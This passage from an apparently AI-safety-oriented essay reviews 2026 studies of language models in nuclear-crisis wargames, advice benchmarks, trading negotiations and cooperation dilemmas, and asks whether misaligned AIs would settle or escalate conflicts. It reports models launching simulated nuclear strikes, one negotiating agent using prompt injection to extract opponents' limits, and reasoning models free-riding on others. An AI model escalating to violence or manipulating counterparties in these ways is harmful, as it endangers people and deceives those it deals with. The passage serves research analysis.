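Changing the objective should separate some of these explanations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. At first, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, going no further than nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the researchers gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

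League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives drive escalation more than the models' dispositions do. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead attribute escalation to training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

The border crisis supports the first explanation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, which might explain some of the difference from Payne's results. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, separately varying who sets the goal and whether players choose from a menu. If objectives drive escalation, a misaligned AI that would lose something it wants in a war has a reason to settle. If training text drives it, the AI might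 escalate out of habit even when a settlement would serve it better.

### Advice without a contest to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice instead of making them compete. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each version of each question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of a model's answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Under 2% recommended using them.

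Part of the large difference between this and 95% comes from counting answers instead of games. If each of the 31 choices in a game had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest could come from the rivalry, the scoring or the way a crisis builds over many turns.

Jensen and colleagues also tested framing by adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers in only three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The sentences made the crisis sound more dangerous but didn't tell the model to win, so they don't test League and Dawson's explanation.

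The country being advised made more difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. That isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. The answers also varied between runs. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% they recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

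In Jensen and colleagues' arms control scenarios, models could only cooperate or refuse, and some refused about 70% of the time. When the researchers let models reject both options in a small sample of these scenarios, 14 of 24 answers rejected both and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A model that refuses unconditional cooperation may therefore still agree to a conditional deal. In Payne's game, models could attach conditions to their public statements but not to their actions. They could not choose to withdraw only if the rival did the same, so the limited set of actions may have made them look less willing to compromise than they were.

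### The same decision in English and Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made victory the explicit goal. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Touchent told the models in the prompt that the country's leaders expected their adviser to win. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the rival couldn't retaliate. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each language. The table shows how often two of the models launched.

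| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Even | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, although it had been cautious in Payne's games without a deadline. Here it was told to win, had no later round to wait for and faced no retaliation. A strike removed any remaining doubt about the result, so destroying a rival that had already lost was not necessarily spiteful. Claude gave removing that doubt as the reason for some of its launches in English.

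Both sides had the same stakes in either language, so an adviser that cared only about victory should have made the same choice in both, but Claude didn't. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude which language to reason in. When it was already winning, Claude launched 93% of the time after reasoning in English and 37% after reasoning in Japanese. It was more likely to mention moral costs when reasoning in Japanese, although the prompt didn't mention them.

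This somewhat supports the idea that training text affects models' decisions, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may dwell more on their victims. But outside the Claude family, only Gemini 3.1 Pro launched much less often in Japanese, while GPT-5.2 and four others showed no such effect. An objective alone can't explain the decision to launch, at least for Claude.

### When both sides can lose

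A fairer test of stubbornness would give both sides something to lose by holding out. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks, including military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game. Across 15 models, 39% of choices weren't the best ones for the two players together.

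Chicken is the game most like a nuclear crisis. Each side does best by holding firm while the other yields, but if neither yields, both get their worst result. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so one who doesn't trust the other may choose the safer action. The table shows how often models chose the action that was best for both players together.

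| Game | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 91% | 91% | 90% | 77% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 18% | 75% | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 31% | 85% | 72% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash never made a concession in Payne's game, yet both did well in Cobben and colleagues' test of Chicken, where a clash is bad for both sides. This is further evidence that the scoring in Payne's game influenced how they behaved as rival leaders. But each scenario in Cobben and colleagues' test involved only one decision, with no history of threats or broken promises. In many of the Chicken scenarios, an outcome where only one side yields also counts as best, so the score doesn't purely measure willingness to yield.

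Gemini's low score in the prisoner's dilemma isn't a mistake if Gemini's only goal is a good result for itself. GPT-5.2's low score in the stag hunt is more troubling, because both players do worse when they play safe. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate, so the obstacle is distrust rather than aggression. Cobben and colleagues found that changing the rules of the games could improve results by up to 31%, and that adding a mediator helped most.

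## Trading agents measured against the theoretical optimum

Trade is a good place to check whether models bargain more efficiently as they become more capable, because both sides can gain from a deal and, in simple cases, economists can calculate what ideal bargainers would do. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with this ideal, using 9,840 negotiations among the models.

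### The game and its ideal solution

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit. A buyer resells it to shoppers for $60 a unit but doesn't know exactly how many they will want. Demand averages 80 units if it is high and 40 if it is low, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Only the buyer knows which case applies, and the seller considers them equally likely. The two sides negotiate the order size and a single payment for the whole order.

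The agents take turns proposing for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they never agree. Each has a discount factor, as in Rubinstein's model, so later deals are worth less. The prompts include the profit formulas, both discount factors and everything else except the buyer's demand, but they don't explain how to play well.

Finding the ideal solution starts with the best order size. An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least a 50% chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Allowing for unsold units, the surplus is about $2,161 with high demand and $961 with low demand, and the payment only divides this surplus.

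A high-demand buyer might pretend that demand is low in order to pay less. It would almost certainly sell all 40 units in the small order, which makes that order worth about $239 more to it than to a real low-demand buyer. If the buyer proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9, Rubinstein's formula gives it 53% of the surplus, so it earns about $1,137 by being honest and $745 by pretending. But if its own discount factor is 0.4, its share falls to 16%, and it earns $338 by being honest and $390 by pretending.

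In that case, a real low-demand buyer has to show that it isn't pretending, which it can do by ordering slightly too little. An order of 36 units reduces the surplus by only $19, but it cuts the extra profit from pretending to $138, down from $239. A high-demand buyer would then earn about $285 by copying the order, which is less than it gets by being honest, so the seller can believe that demand is low.

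If the seller proposes first, its best opening offer is one that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Ideal bargainers therefore need one round when the buyer starts and 1.5 on average when the seller starts, or 1.25 overall. They always reach a deal and lose less than 4% of the surplus to delay.

### How close the models came

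In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average instead of 1.25.

| | Deals | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
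| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Ideal bargainers | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The models lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. The loss was smallest when both sides were patient and largest when an impatient buyer faced a patient seller.

More capable models clearly did better before the cost of delay was subtracted. They also rarely accepted contracts that lost them money, which the prompts had forbidden. Two older models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accepted most of these contracts (in 36% and 20% of their negotiations, respectively). The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason at length, and it accepted them in 2.9%. In about four fifths of the cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it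 could expect to earn from its sales. An agent with almost any goal would want to correct this error.

The flagship models lose their advantage once delay is counted. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before accounting for delay, but it took 3.75 rounds on average and kept only 50.8% after delay, the least of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, kept the most, at 79.3%.

Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers that went first typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between the best orders for high and low demand. Buyers that went first proposed about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, which is close to ideal. Yet the negotiations buyers opened took just as long, so the models must also have spent rounds haggling over the payment.

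Sellers that held out longer sometimes earned more. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini, it took 2.46 rounds and earned $931 on average. With the roles reversed, GPT-5 mini took 2.03 rounds and earned $680. Some of the delay may therefore be a way for one side to get more, as in Abreu and Gul's model, and a selfish agent would have no reason to stop using it.

In practice, a round of messages between models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of real costs. But they prompted the models to maximise their profit after discounting, so two copies that haggle for three rounds are doing badly by that standard. More reasoning seems to help. When Liang and Xu increased GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it agreed sooner and kept more of the surplus after discounting.

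### Who gets the surplus

Models from different developers divided the surplus very differently. The table shows the buyer's share when each model negotiated with itself.

| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

The 91% shows that Qwen3-Max bargained weakly as a seller, though an uneven split isn't a bargaining failure. When selling to other developers' flagship models, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

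Despite these differences, all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement when Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different developers, and every pairing captured at least 95% of the surplus before accounting for delay. When Stastny and colleagues' separately trained agents had learned different norms, they often failed, either punishing each other or sticking to their own choices. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, one side usually gave way. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, and Qwen3-Max tended to respond with offers only slightly above its costs.

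The models also split more evenly than theory predicted. When the buyer was patient and the seller wasn't, the buyer got 71% rather than the predicted share of about 91%. When the seller was the patient one, the buyer got 40% rather than 13%. A shared preference for equal shares, perhaps learned from human writing, could make agreement easier. But *LLM Rationalis?* reports that four leading models opened near the extremes of the possible range and didn't adapt to how much bargaining power they had.

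In *Used Car Salesbots?*, five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggled over groceries and closed at least 97.5% of deals, but they used their information badly. A side that knew both reservation prices did worse than one that knew only its own, although in theory it should do better. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 each knew both prices, the buyer got 52% of the surplus, but when only the seller knew both, the buyer got 70%. The uninformed side made ambitious offers, and the informed side moved towards them.

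### A market run by Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled in the office chat system without consulting the employees again. In the run whose deals Anthropic honoured, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

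Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was only $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller effect in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more.

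A better price for one side of a trade is a worse price for the other, so these price gains don't show that stronger models make a market more efficient. The extra deals might show that, but nobody calculated how many worthwhile trades the agents missed. Not every completed deal was worthwhile either, since one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Some employees had told their agents to haggle hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices or chances of a sale, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. With only 69 participants, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The market also wasn't especially competitive, since the participants were colleagues trading things they could spare.

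### Would a market reward aggression?

Bargaining style mattered more in a much larger competition. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people from over 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, rental contracts and job offers. GPT-4.5 rated the instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being forceful and pressing one's own interests).

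Warm agents reached more deals, and this made them more successful overall, although they earned fewer points in the contract negotiations they completed. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one. When haggling over a price, they still claimed more on average after counting the failures. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, dominance had no clear overall benefit. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

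A simple example shows why some wasteful aggression might persist in a market. Suppose each deal creates a surplus of 100, and ordinary agents close 95% of their deals and take half the surplus, for an average of 47.5. An aggressive agent closes only 85% but takes 60%, for an average of 51. Its owner will keep using it because it earns more, although its partners' average falls to 34 and the combined total falls from 95 to 85. The aggressive agent loses its advantage only if its deal rate drops below about 79% or enough partners avoid it. If one in ten refused to deal with it, its average would fall to 46.

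The competition scored agents partly on the impression they left on their partners. One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make opponents reveal their limits, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for impression, which hurt its overall ranking. In a real market, a bad impression hurts an agent only if partners remember it and have alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues tested only one-off negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

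Training agents directly for profit may give worse results than competition between written instructions. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, training a buyer and a seller together, each rewarded for its own profit, made bargaining more aggressive, favoured the seller and reduced the total gains below those of the untrained models. Every pair in that game could gain from trading and the price didn't affect the total, so the loss must have come from missed deals.

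A market therefore removes aggression that hurts the aggressor more than it helps. This should eliminate the crudest stubbornness, but an agent whose partners usually concede still has reason to hold out.

### Reasoning models in group dilemmas

Some results suggest that better reasoning can make agents cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player chooses whether to contribute to a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone puts in 100, each gets back 200. But a player's own 100 adds only 50 to its share, so it earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do.

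GPT-4o contributed in 96% of games when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often the models cooperated in one-off games.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
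| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Not every model showed the drop. Claude's behaviour hardly changed when its reasoning was switched on, and this is the clearest comparison because the same model played with and without reasoning. The models in the other pairs may have differed in many aspects of their training. One of GPT-4o's reasoning sequences also ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which may have made it more likely to keep the money.

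Refusing to contribute can be an error for a selfish agent when a game is repeated, though it isn't in a one-off game. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

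In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over 15 rounds, even though agents could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens but earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed.

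By 2026, whether a model used reasoning no longer predicted whether it cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four dilemmas. All six consistently defected in one-off games, with or without reasoning. (Affonso's tests, which included repeated games, found large differences between developers' models.) *CoopEval* then changed the rules in four ways: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' past behaviour, offering a mediator that could act for them, or letting them sign contracts.

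Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Selfish agents should then cooperate. A mediator that acts for everyone who delegates to it has a similar effect, like a limited version of the merged AI that Dai proposed. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the highest-earning models spread, contracts and mediators produced even more cooperation. Repeating the game was much less reliable when partners varied.

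This helps explain why capable models do well in trade and badly in group dilemmas. A sale binds both sides at once, so a buyer can't take the goods and keep the money. An agent benefits from accepting a profitable contract, but it usually doesn't benefit from contributing to a common pot unless something makes the others contribute too.

Self-interest doesn't explain every failure. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in groups of ten where agents lost nothing by helping others. o3, a strong model, achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. General ability didn't predict performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Some uncooperative behaviour may be easy to change. *SODE* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to focus on short-term gains, but that prompts emphasising the long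 run can make them reciprocate again.

### Why success in trade may not carry over

Liang and Xu's results are good evidence that stronger models make fewer costly mistakes in a well-defined trade, but a conflict between misaligned AIs would differ from such a trade in ways that make agreement harder.

The trading models were given the rules, the profit formulas and each other's patience. They had to infer only one fact, which had two possible values. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when patience is private. Rival AIs might have to estimate each other's goals, hidden capabilities and willingness to fight all at once. Both could also be too optimistic about winning a fight, a mistake that can't arise in the trading game because it involves no fighting.

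Neither trader could attack the other, whether to seize the goods or to strike first, and neither could gain power during the talks or break a signed contract. The game therefore leaves out Fearon's commitment problem, and the worst threat an agent can make is to walk away.

Trading partners also have much more room for a deal than rivals who can fight. Both get nothing if they fail to agree, so any division of the surplus is better than none. A seller that insists on 65% can still reach a deal if the buyer yields. But in the example of the resource worth 100, a rival offered 35 would do better by fighting, which is worth 40 to it.

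For the same reason, a high deal rate in trade is only weak evidence about how spiteful the agents are. Suppose each trader counts every dollar the other gains as a loss of fifty cents. Both would still accept any split that gives each of them at least a third of the surplus. In the conflict example, the same amount of spite would shrink the acceptable range to between 47 and 53.

Finally, a low failure rate is good enough in trade, where a failure means only a missed deal, but a single failure in a conflict could be a disaster. The flagship models Liang and Xu tested reached agreement in all 2,160 of their negotiations with copies of themselves and with other developers' flagships. By the usual 95% statistical standard, their failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 720. At that rate, two AIs that had to settle 100 disputes would have a 13% chance of failing at least once.
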